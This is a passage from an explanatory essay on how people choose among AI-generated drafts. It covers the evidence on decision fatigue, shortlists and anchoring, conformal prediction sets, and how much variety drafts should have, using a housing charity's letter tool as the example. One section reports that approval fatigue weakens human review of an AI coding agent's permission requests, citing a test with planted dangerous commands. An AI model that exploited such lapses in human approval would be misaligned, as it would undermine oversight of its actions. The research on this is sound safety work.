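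Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected in 2011 that the order of cases wasn't random. People involved in the hearings told them that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session, and these prisoners are less likely to get parole. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they adjusted for whether a prisoner had a lawyer.

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that a judge who never tires could produce much the same pattern. His simulated judge has a rough time limit for each session and doesn't start a case that would run past it. Favourable cases take longer, so with five minutes left, only 12% of them would still fit, compared with 46% of unfavourable ones. The last cases in a session are therefore mostly unfavourable, and the postponed favourable cases come first after the break.

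This explanation requires judges to guess which cases will be long, but Danziger and colleagues say the judges knew nothing about the next case. When Glöckner simulated judges without that foresight, the drop was only about 15%. It occurred because the original analysis left out the last 5% of cases in each session, which removed more long cases than short ones.

The size of the effect is also suspicious. Glöckner puts it at 1.96 standard deviations, more than twice the usual threshold for a large effect in psychology. The psychologist Daniël Lakens argues in Nautilus that no psychological mechanism could be this strong and that people should dismiss the finding.

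Newer data from the same parole boards show a much smaller drop. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, analysed 804 rulings, including those at the ends of sessions, and found that approvals fell from about 60% to about 30%. By Glöckner's measure, that is roughly 0.7 standard deviations. The drop remained when they compared only prisoners with lawyers or only those without, and they found little sign that judges were planning around a time limit. Approvals do seem to have fallen during sessions, but two of the four researchers also worked on the original study, so an independent team has yet to confirm the result.

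Even so, a judge who refuses more parole requests may still distinguish good candidates from bad ones as well as before, but demand more of them. A selector who must pick one draft can't become stricter in this way, so the parole study is weak evidence about how his accuracy would change.

### Ego depletion

Danziger and colleagues cautiously suggested that the judges were mentally depleted. They drew on the theory of ego depletion, which psychologists introduced in 1998. According to the theory, self-control uses up a limited resource, so people who have just exerted it have less left for the next task.

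Large attempts to confirm the theory have failed. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* combined results from 23 laboratories and 2,141 people. Glöckner reports its effect as 0.04 standard deviations, not significantly different from zero.

Critics said the replication had used an unusual task, so for *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) asked experts in the field to propose better ones. In one version, people crossed out letters in a text under easy or hard rules, then worked on unsolvable puzzles to measure their persistence. Across 36 laboratories and 3,531 people, the effect was 0.06 standard deviations and not statistically significant. The data were four times more likely if there was no effect than if there was an effect of the size the researchers expected.

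This analysis left out 30% of the participants, mostly for reasons such as making too many errors or using a phone. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08, which was statistically significant but still tiny. These experiments show that one demanding task has little effect on the next. They don't test what happens after six hours of work, and a person can tire over a day even if the theory of a limited resource is wrong.

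### Decisions at work

Many field studies report patterns that fit decision fatigue. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* describes research in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shifts went on, and more opioids for back pain towards the end of the day. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts, in which financial analysts became less accurate and relied more on simple rules as they issued more forecasts in a day. The forecasts are more relevant to a selection step because they have a right answer. But analysts can choose which company to cover first, and leaving the hardest until last would produce the same decline in accuracy.

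Andersson and colleagues designed their study to avoid this problem. They obtained data on 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, where 174 nurses rated how urgently callers needed care. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and methods before they saw the data. They predicted that tired nurses would more often give their usual rating for that type of complaint, and would rate calls as more urgent to be safe.

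In the early afternoon, nurses near the end of a shift worked alongside nurses who had just started, and the system gave both groups calls from the same pool of patients. The nurses finishing a shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while those starting had worked for about half an hour and taken four. The tired nurses rated calls only 0.07 points higher on a five-point scale, or 0.05 standard deviations, and their odds of giving their usual rating were 7% higher, which could easily be chance. A comparison of calls before and after breaks found small differences in the opposite direction from what fatigue would predict. In all four tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had one.

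In the same data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 15% of calls at eight in the morning, 19% at six in the evening and 21% at midnight. Andersson and colleagues think that the calls themselves were probably different, for instance because other clinics had closed, but the rise could easily be mistaken for decision fatigue. Studies that rely on the time of day, as many of those reporting decision fatigue do, can't rule out such differences.

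Their result is good evidence against a large move towards defaults during a normal work shift. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, because nobody checked whether the ratings were correct. Nurses could have made more errors in both directions without changing their average rating. They also used software that guided them through each call, which may have kept their judgments steady.

### People who approve what an AI does

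Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can ask its user for permission before running a command. These requests can lead to what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the requests. This doesn't prove that users are careless, since nearly all the commands may be harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they are willing to refuse some things, though plans probably also need changing more often than commands do.

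A better test is whether people notice a command they should refuse. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous one. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked it. The blocking rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the apparent steep decline comes from comparing different people. Testers who approve everything quickly may have got through more requests, which would lower the later figure even if nobody tired. Learning could also contribute, because 50 harmless requests are a reason to expect the next one to be harmless. The testers weren't protecting their own code, and Anthropic was using the results to argue for replacing these requests with an automatic check.

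Fatigue can explain only a small part of the failure. If the testers had blocked 17% of the dangerous commands throughout, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143 and still approved more than 870. Shortening the sessions would have helped much less than writing requests that people would read from the start.

The evidence on how people feel is self-reported. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard Business Review article, describes a survey of 1,488 US workers about mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced this fatigue, and people who oversaw several AI agents were most at risk. ITPro reports that the share was 26% in marketing and about 9% among managers.

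Bedard and colleagues link this fatigue to more errors, but their survey relies on people's own reports of both. Someone with a hard job may report more of each. The survey is a reason to look after people who supervise AI all day, but it can't show whether they choose worse in the afternoon than in the morning.

### What a decline would cost

Suppose the caseworker starts the day as reliable as the tenant, at 0.54, and finishes at 0.30. His accuracy falls from 0.73 to 0.55, and his gain from sixteen drafts falls by a quarter, from 12.9 points to 9.7. By then he would gain less from sixteen drafts than the 10.4 points he gained from eight in the morning. If his reliability falls steadily, he loses an average of about 12% of the gain over the whole day.

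Relying on the default can do just as much harm. If the drafts are in random order and he sends the top one unread a quarter of the time, his lapse rate is 25%, even if he judges the rest as well as ever.

### Checking for decline

One of these two kinds of decline is much easier to detect than the other. The table gives the number of checks needed early in the session, and again late, for an 80% chance of detecting each change.

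| What to check | Early | Late | Checks needed at each stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often he agrees with himself on repeated pairs | 68% | 60% | about 500 |
| Correlation between his two scores for the same letter | 0.54 | 0.30 | about 185 |
| How often he picks the better letter when it is 20 points better | 94% | 82% | about 120 |
| How often he sends the top draft, if he starts doing so unread in a quarter of cases | 6% | 30% | about 40 |

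The last check needs no extra reading, because every real choice counts towards it. The others take too many checks for one person in one day, so a charity has to combine results from many sessions or several caseworkers. A workable procedure is:

1. Fix the length of each session in advance and put the cases in random order. If the caseworker can leave long cases for tomorrow, his late choices will be different from his early ones for the reason Glöckner described.
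2. Shuffle the drafts within each set and record the position of the one he picks.
3. Add pairs with a known answer near the beginning and end of each session. One way to make them is to take a good letter and give a copy of it a real fault, such as a wrong legal deadline. The faults should vary and take some reading to find, because obvious ones test only whether he is awake.
4. Repeat a few ordinary pairs at the same stage of two different sessions. If he judges a pair once when fresh and once when tired, we would expect 63% agreement, which is harder to tell from 68% than the 60% for two tired judgments.

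If each session starts and ends with six known-answer pairs, collecting 120 at each stage takes twenty sessions, or four sessions for each of five caseworkers. At two minutes a letter, reading the twelve pairs in a session takes 48 minutes, so this much checking suits large operations, or options such as images and commands that people can judge in seconds.

The charity can then use the combined results to limit session length. If accuracy on the known-answer pairs falls from 94% to 90%, the caseworker has lost about a tenth of his gain, and at 82% he has lost a quarter. The charity might end sessions before the point where accuracy usually drops below 90%. With 120 pairs, the measured accuracy can easily be off by 5 points, so the charity should keep collecting results before treating the limit as exact.

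A rule for stopping during a session is useful mainly for catching a collapse in judgment. Suppose the caseworker stops if he gets two or more of the last six known-answer pairs wrong. He would stop 5% of the time if he were still fresh and 89% of the time if he were guessing. But he would stop only 29% of the time if his reliability had fallen to 0.30, so passing the test doesn't show that he is still judging well.

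Some known-answer pairs should also come straight after breaks. If his accuracy recovers on those pairs, shorter sessions or more breaks should help. If it stays low, he may need more time for each letter or more varied work.

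## Choosing how many and how varied the options should be

An AI can write a hundred letters while a tenant reads one, so she will usually see only some of what it could offer. If the AI ranks its drafts and shows her the best few, she benefits from its judgment as well as her own. Suppose it writes 64 drafts and scores them, and its scores correlate at 0.5 with quality by her standard. The eight highest-scoring drafts are about 8 points better than average. Choosing among them gains her nearly 9 points more, for a total of about 17 points above average. If she chose among eight drafts picked at random, she would gain only 10.4 points.

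Now suppose a second tenant wants the opposite kind of letter, so that the AI's scores have a correlation of −0.5 with quality by his standard. The drafts on the same shortlist are then, on average, 8 points worse for him than a random draft. Choosing among them only just makes up for this, and he ends up about 1 point above a random draft. Choosing from eight random drafts would have gained him 10.4 points, the same as for her. The shortlist improved her letter because the AI's scores roughly matched her taste, but they ran against his, so it took away most of his control over the result.

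### When a shortlist beats either judge alone

Three letters are enough to show how a shortlist can help in the model by Donahue and colleagues, where the aim is to end up with the best of all the items. Let A be the best letter, B the next and C the worst. The AI and the tenant each rank them with some errors. Donahue and colleagues use the Mallows model for their proofs, in which a ranking becomes less likely by a fixed factor for every pair it puts in the wrong order. With a factor of two, the probabilities are:

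| Ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 38% |
| A, C, B | 1 | 19% |
| B, A, C | 1 | 19% |
| B, C, A | 2 | 9.5% |
| C, A, B | 2 | 9.5% |
| C, B, A | 3 | 5% |

Either judge alone puts A first 57% of the time. If the AI shows its top two, there are three possible shortlists:

- A and B, 57% of the time. The tenant then picks A with probability 67%.
- A and C, 29% of the time. She then picks A with probability 76%, because C is easier to tell from A.
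- B and C, 14% of the time. She can't pick A.

Together they find A 60% of the time (0.57 × 0.67 + 0.29 × 0.76). The improvement is small, but it doesn't require either judge to get better.

The proof compares rescues, where the tenant picks A after the AI ranked it second, with losses, where she rejects A after the AI ranked it first. Swapping A with the AI's first choice in both rankings turns any rescue into a loss, and each loss comes from exactly one rescue, so there are equally many of each. The benefit must therefore come from rescues being more probable. When the AI shows two items, the swap corrects exactly one pair in its ranking and puts at least one pair in hers in the wrong order. If the tenant and the AI are equally accurate, each loss is at most as probable as the rescue it came from, and sometimes less probable.

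*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) extends the result from two items to any shortlist longer than one item and shorter than the full list. With any such shortlist, the person does better than she would alone.

When the judges differ in accuracy, it matters which is better. A tenant who finds the best of three letters 67% of the time on her own can still benefit from an AI that finds it only 60% of the time. But if the AI finds it 71% of the time, letting her choose gives a slightly worse result than using the AI's own pick.

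### Anchoring on the AI's order

The benefit depends on the tenant forming her own opinion. If she sees a numbered list, she may start from the AI's order and adjust it, which psychologists call anchoring. In the extreme case, she takes the AI's ranking as the truth, and picks its first option 67% of the time and its second 33% of the time. A is first in 57% of the AI's rankings and second in 29%, so she ends up with A 48% of the time, compared with 57% if the AI had sent only its first option.

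Milder anchoring is enough to remove the benefit. If she gives the AI's ranking a quarter of the weight and the true order three quarters, she finds A 57% of the time, no more often than either judge alone. In simulations with five items, Donahue and colleagues found that the pair could still do better than either judge when anchoring was weak or the shortlist was short. With strong anchoring, showing just one item can be best.

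Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested something close to this. Their questions covered general knowledge, long documents and whether an AI assistant was behaving deceptively. For the questions where the model GPT-5-mini was least confident, 46 people saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own. Their accuracy on the 122 test questions was 38.3%, compared with 28.4% for people without help. The AI alone scored 37.7%, less than one question below the people who saw its answers.

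People improved mostly by accepting the AI's correct answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI's main answer was right, but where it was wrong the gain was only 5.3 points and could be due to chance. The researchers noticed that people held on to the first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was correct. Both obstacles from the model were present, since the AI was more accurate than the participants and they were anchored by the order of its suggestions. The participants weren't experts, and people who know a subject well might overrule the AI more successfully.

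### Leaving out the runner-up

Song and colleagues show that the best shortlist can come from an AI whose preferences differ from the tenant's. An AI that makes errors at the same rate as before but ranks C above B will more often show A with C than with B, and the tenant confuses A with C less often than with B. Together they find A 63% of the time, compared with 60% when the AI has the right order. If the AI made no errors, they would find A 76% of the time when it showed A with C and 67% when it showed A with B.

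When only the best item has any value, Song and colleagues prove that the most helpful ranking puts it first and the others in reverse order. Moving the best item down always makes the ranking less helpful.

The second-best letter has value too. Suppose A is worth 68 points, B 63 and C 40. When the tenant chooses between A and B, the letter she picks is worth 66 points on average. When she chooses between A and C, the average falls to 61, because her mistakes, though rarer, each lose 28 points instead of 5. Song and colleagues likewise find that misalignment does harm when the person is very noisy or when the items in the wrong order are both near the top.

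The main illustration is a driver, Alice, who would pick her best route 90% of the time from three and otherwise mistake the second-best for it. If the map shows only the best and the worst, she always picks the best. This improves her result, but it also rules out the second route for everyone, including a driver who prefers it and might have found it 90% of the time from the full list. A map that could reliably identify Alice's favourite could also have shown her that route alone. The shortlist makes her more likely to get what she wants only because it was already based on her preference, so her success is weak evidence of her control.

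The problem grows when one shortlist has to serve many people. Song and colleagues prove that showing everyone's favourites and nothing else leaves everyone better off than choosing alone, if each person cares only about their favourite and at least one item is nobody's favourite. A housing charity might therefore include a firm, a friendly and a factual letter, and drop drafts that no tenant would pick. A little randomness can also help, because an occasional draft for a minority taste is valuable to the tenants who want it, and the others can usually recognise that it isn't for them.

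Song and colleagues also used about 5,000 real rankings of five kinds of sushi to simulate diners choosing, with some errors, from a fixed menu of three. Beyond a certain level of accuracy, making diners more accurate reduced the share who benefited from the menu. The menu with the highest total satisfaction helped considerably fewer people than a menu built from the most common ranking. A charity whose tenants judge letters well should therefore be more cautious about shortening the list.

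### Holding people to the shortlist

Computer scientists have developed a method called conformal prediction that lets the length of the shortlist vary. It uses a model's scores to build a prediction set, which is a list of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The set is longer when the model is less certain.

Whether a larger set of answers helps depends on how well the person choosing can recognise the right one. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) contrasts an expert, who always recognises the right answer when the set contains it, with a guesser, who picks from the set at random. Suppose a set of ten contains the right answer 95% of the time and a set of three contains it 80% of the time. The expert does better with the set of ten (95% against 80%), while the guesser does better with the set of three (27% against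 9.5%). Most people are in between, and *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a set doesn't show how credible each answer is, so people have to find their own way of choosing.

Varying the number of options seems to help. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with methods fixed in advance. They found that people were more accurate with conformal sets, which vary in size, than with fixed-size sets that were equally likely to contain the right answer. A letter-writing assistant could similarly show three drafts when the request is clear and more when it could mean several things.

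Most of these systems don't let people choose anything outside the set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) compared this strict rule with a lenient one, in which people labelling images could also answer "Other" and pick any label. People did better on average under the strict rule. But a strict rule can lead someone to a wrong answer when they would have been right alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, give a method for keeping such cases below a chosen rate, and find a trade-off between limiting this harm and raising average accuracy.

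In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) applied the strict rule to a long series of choices. In their game, 1,600 people fought forest fires on a grid of 100 tiles. At each step the player put out one burning tile while the fire spread at random from the others. An AI scored every burning tile from 0 to 1, and players could choose only among tiles whose scores were within a set margin of the highest. A margin of 0 leaves the decision to the AI, apart from a little added randomness, and a margin of 1 allows any burning tile.

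Players did best with a margin of about 0.1, scoring about 30% better than people with a free choice and 2.3% better than the AI alone. These figures imply that the players' choices account for only a small part of the improvement over people with a free choice, and the AI for the rest. The 2.3% advantage may be a little too high because the researchers tried many margins and reported the one with the best results, which makes the estimate prone to the optimizer's curse.

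These experiments all had an agreed goal, such as the right label or the fewest burnt tiles, and measured how well people achieved it. When a tenant is choosing a letter that suits her, nobody else can tell whether the shortlist has left out the right one. She should therefore be able to reject every draft or ask for something different, even if people who label images do better without that freedom.

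### Feeling in control

Some earlier experiments asked people how they felt about the number of options, but they used language models that are now very old and tested short phrases rather than whole documents. In *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition* (Buschek, Zürn and Eiband, 2021), 156 people each wrote four emails, with no suggestions or with one, three or six at a time from GPT-2.

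| Suggestions shown | How often people accepted one | Time to choose one | Time to write the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 196 seconds |
| 1 | 10% | 2.4 seconds | 188 seconds |
| 3 | 15% | 4.0 seconds | 209 seconds |
| 6 | 19% | 5.5 seconds | 247 seconds |

If each suggestion had the same independent 10% chance of being acceptable, people would have accepted one from 27% of the lists of three and 47% of the lists of six. The actual rates were far lower, probably because the lists contained the model's most likely phrases, which often resemble each other. People also chose suggestions lower in the list less often. In lists of six, they chose the first suggestion 5.8% of the times they saw it and the last 1.6%. The model had put its most likely phrases at the top, so this difference combines the effects of position and quality.

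Most people felt they were the author, and the number of suggestions had no significant effect on this. The suggestions still changed what they wrote. In birthday emails, phrases with "lovely" were 14 times as common without suggestions, while phrases like "hope you are doing well" were 4 to 12 times as common with them.

In *Choice Over Control*, Dang, Goller and colleagues (2023) did find that people felt less in control with one suggestion than with three. They had 129 people write short stories and arguments with either one or three suggestions from a version of GPT-3. The odds of a higher control rating with one suggestion were 0.67 times the odds with three. People accepted a suggestion in 55% of attempts with one and 74% with three, and 75 people said they preferred several suggestions, while 23 preferred one. However, the single suggestion appeared inside the text and the three appeared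 in a separate list, so the layout could explain part of the difference.

In half of the tasks, people could also type an instruction, such as "suggest a cocktail". This made them feel more able to influence the text, but also more distracted, and they used it for only about one request in five.

Felt control is worth measuring because people may abandon a tool that makes them feel powerless. But a tenant who picks from sixteen letters that are all firm may feel in charge and have little actual control. Acceptance rates don't show how much control people have either, because someone who accepts everything has a perfect rate and selects nothing. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) uses a better design. In it, 129 students each decided which of eight AI suggestions to accept for a piece of writing, after the researchers had made four sound and four flawed. Subtracting the number of flawed suggestions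 a student accepts from the number of sound ones shows whether they are selecting at all, since accepting all eight gives a score of zero.

None of these experiments measured actual control directly. Measuring it would take a larger version of the test with two tenants and the same drafts. Suppose half of a group must pick the firmest of eight letters and the other half the friendliest, and the letters' firmness has a standard deviation of 10 points. If people judge firmness with the tenant's accuracy and read all eight, the average firmness of the two groups' letters will differ by about 21 points, or by about 7 if the standard deviation is 5.

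### What variety costs

More varied drafts increase the tenant's gain, but an AI that moves away from its usual style may write worse letters on average. The gain formula shows how much worse they can be before variety stops paying. Suppose the charity can raise the spread in quality from 10 points to 15:

| Drafts she reads | Gain with a spread of 10 | Gain with a spread of 15 | Largest fall in average quality worth accepting |
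|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.1 points | 7.2 points | 3.1 points |
| 4 | 7.5 points | 13.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 8 | 10.4 points | 18.1 points | 7.7 points |
| 16 | 12.9 points | 22.5 points | 9.6 points |

When more variety lowers the average quality of the drafts, someone who reads eight and picks the best can accept quite a large drop, while someone who sends the first draft unread gets the lower average with no benefit. Variety helps only if the drafts differ in quality by the selector's standard, so putting eight letters in different fonts doesn't help.

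It can be hard to get an AI to vary its output. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) measured how close each idea was to the average of the others, so a lower score means more variety. In one dataset, human ideas scored 0.61. Ideas produced with AI scored 0.76 when the request was for several solutions, and 0.82 when the AI also took on a random persona. People often use personas to get variety, but here they seem to have reduced it. Asking directly for the difference one wants, such as one letter that threatens legal action and one that doesn't, is probably more reliable.

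People may also avoid the unusual options in a varied set. In *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, 50 people chose their favourite from sets of eight posters. The researchers had made the posters by hand and arranged those for each theme on a scale from very plain (−3) to very busy (+3). Varied sets covered the whole scale, while similar sets stayed between −1 and +1. People chose one of two central posters in 56% of the varied sets and 34% of the similar ones. The researchers conclude that variety makes people more likely to choose central options.

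The study doesn't show that variety makes people choose central designs more often. The researchers counted choices of only two central posters, which were in both kinds of set, but the similar sets also had two other central posters. If all four were equally popular, people chose a central poster in 68% of the similar sets, which is more than in the varied ones.

People favoured the centre of the varied sets, choosing it 56% of the time, when choosing at random would have given 25%. The order of the posters was random, so position can't explain this. It could be the compromise effect, or the posters at the ends may have been too plain or too busy for most people, in which case they chose well. One could test this by putting the same poster in the middle of one set and at the edge of another. If people choose it more often in the middle, the set is influencing their taste. If they don't,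 the extreme posters are just less popular, and the AI should vary the posters in some other way.

### A procedure for setting the number

Suppose the charity is building a tool that writes letters for tenants. It can decide what to show them as follows.

1. **Measure accuracy and spread.** A retest on pairs of real drafts gives a reliability of 0.54, and careful comparisons of a few pairs reveal no large stable bias. Tenants' careful scores for a random sample of drafts have a standard deviation of 10 points.

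2. **Measure how many drafts people examine at each list length, and calculate the gain.** Suppose planted letters and logs of opened drafts give these results:

| Drafts shown | Drafts examined | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4.1 points |
| 4 | 4 | 7.5 points |
| 8 | 6 | 9.3 points |
| 16 | 6.7 | 9.7 points |

Going from eight drafts to sixteen adds less than half a point, so eight is a sensible maximum. If the retest shows that people judge less accurately with longer lists, the charity should use the lower accuracy for those rows.

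3. **Remove near-duplicates.** If eight drafts are really four pairs of near-copies, a tenant who reads all eight gains only as much as from four. Similarity scores can find candidates, but a person or another AI should check what differs. The tool should keep the better one and replace the other with a draft that differs in something tenants care about.

4. **Shuffle what remains.** The AI's ranking can decide which drafts to show, as long as tenants don't see it. The tool should leave out rank numbers and labels such as "recommended", and put the drafts in a new random order for each tenant.

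5. **Show four first and four more on request.** Suppose a tenant asks for more whenever the best of the first four seems less good than usual, which happens half the time. She reads six letters on average and gains about 10.0 points, compared with 9.3 if she always reads six, for the same reason that satisficing beats reading a fixed number. The second four should include kinds of letter that were missing from the first, and she should also be able to say what was wrong, for instance that all four were too harsh.

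6. **Test the result with real users.** The charity can assign tenants at random to four drafts, eight drafts or four with more on request, and compare the quality of the letters they choose, as in a test for choice overload. It should measure control separately by giving testers opposite goals and comparing the letters they pick, and ask them how much control they felt they had. If a longer list raises felt control but the two groups' letters differ no more than before, the extra drafts haven't given people any more control.
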